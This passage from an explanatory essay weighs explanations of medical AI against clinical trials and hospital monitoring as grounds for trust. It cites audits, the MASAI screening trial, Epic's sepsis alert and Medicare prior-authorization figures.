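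Others have tried to improve the explanations. In 2023, a team that included DeGrave audited AI systems for skin cancer by generating pairs of images that differed only in ways that changed a system's answer. Dermatologists then described the differences. The systems relied on the pigmentation of the lesion, as dermatologists do, but also on the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph. This method answers the first objection fairly well because it shows what the model responded to as well as where. However, the audit took experts many hours and examined whole systems, so it doesn't help a doctor assess the result for an individual patient.

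Defenders can also point to faults that people have found using explanations. *The ethics of data mining in healthcare*, a 2025 review, cites audits at several hospitals that used SHAP and found that sepsis tools treated men and women differently. It also describes explanations of electrocardiograms that let cardiologists confirm that a model was using the shape of the heartbeat rather than incidental facts about the patient. Ghassemi and colleagues could accept both examples, since people used the explanations to examine a model rather than to decide how to treat a patient.

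The disagreement is therefore narrower than the title suggests, and is about whether a clinician should see an explanation beside each prediction. *Trustworthy and ethical AI-enabled cardiovascular care* reports a middle position, that clinicians may not need detailed explanations of validated predictions but should know the main factors behind them. For heatmaps, the evidence from Jabbour and colleagues mostly supports Ghassemi's side. The 2025 melanoma study suggests that explanations in a specialist's own vocabulary may do better, which is compatible with Ghassemi's argument because it is about *current* approaches.

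### Clinical trials and monitoring

Validation may be the better ground for trust, but medicine has little of the strongest kind. Abulibdeh and colleagues looked for registered trials of all 1,357 authorised devices. They found trials for 34, and only three had a main outcome that matters directly to patients, such as death or serious illness. Most of the rest measured diagnostic accuracy. Only three of the 1,059 radiology devices had a registered trial. The researchers found the trials through links in the FDA's summaries, so they will have missed some, but the true number would have to be many times higher for registered trials to be common.

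Manufacturers bring most AI devices to the US market by showing that each is substantially equivalent to an earlier device, which may itself have had little testing. Reimbursement often doesn't depend on evidence of benefit either, so a manufacturer gains little from paying for a trial.

A good trial can measure how an AI system affects care, which no explanation of the system can do. In the Swedish MASAI trial, nearly 106,000 women had breast screening either with AI support or with the usual reading by two radiologists. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual reading, and reduced the number of readings by 44%. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, so the detection figures alone don't prove that women lived longer. But the trial tested the whole screening process, including how radiologists responded to the software, and its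 result doesn't depend on anyone understanding the network.

Monitoring can reveal failures that explanations would not. Hundreds of US hospitals used a sepsis alert from the records company Epic. When researchers at one hospital system checked it, the alert had missed 67% of patients with sepsis while going off for 18% of all patients. An explanation of each alert could have listed sensible reasons, such as a fast pulse and a high temperature, but it would not have revealed the patients the alert missed.

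Each kind of evidence has different blind spots:

| Fault | Inspecting the model | Testing on past data | A trial or monitoring in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma patients rated low-risk | Reveals it, if a clinician looks | Misses it | Reveals it, perhaps after patients have died |
| COVID-19 models that read corner markers | Suggests it, and edited images can confirm it | Often reveals a loss of accuracy at other hospitals | Reveals it if accuracy falls |
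| A sepsis alert that misses most cases | Unlikely to reveal it | Reveals it, if the data are local | Reveals it |
| A wrong fact in one patient's record | Reveals it, if the reader knows the truth | Misses it | Misses it |

The asthma case is the strongest reason not to rely on performance figures alone, because inspecting the model could reveal the danger before anyone acted on its predictions. Monitoring can also make a useful model appear to be getting worse. If a sepsis alert leads a nurse to start treatment early and the patient recovers, the alert may look like a false alarm. A trial avoids this problem by comparing patients whose clinicians received alerts with patients whose clinicians didn't, but its result may no longer hold after the developer updates the model.

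In the 2023 data from Nong and colleagues, only 61% of the hospitals that used predictive models had tested them for accuracy on their own patients, and only 44% had tested them for bias. Now that the model card is gone, Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to put the 31 facts into their purchase contracts, monitor the tools themselves and record each alert that staff override.

Such records can be revealing even when nobody can explain the model. Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, is testing AI that helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the software approved 62% of requests, and clinicians' review of the rest raised the total to 84%. The reviewers therefore approved about 58% of the requests that the software had not. These were not necessarily mistakes, because the software may have been passing doubtful cases to reviewers as intended, but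 many patients would not have had their treatment approved if the software's answer had been final.
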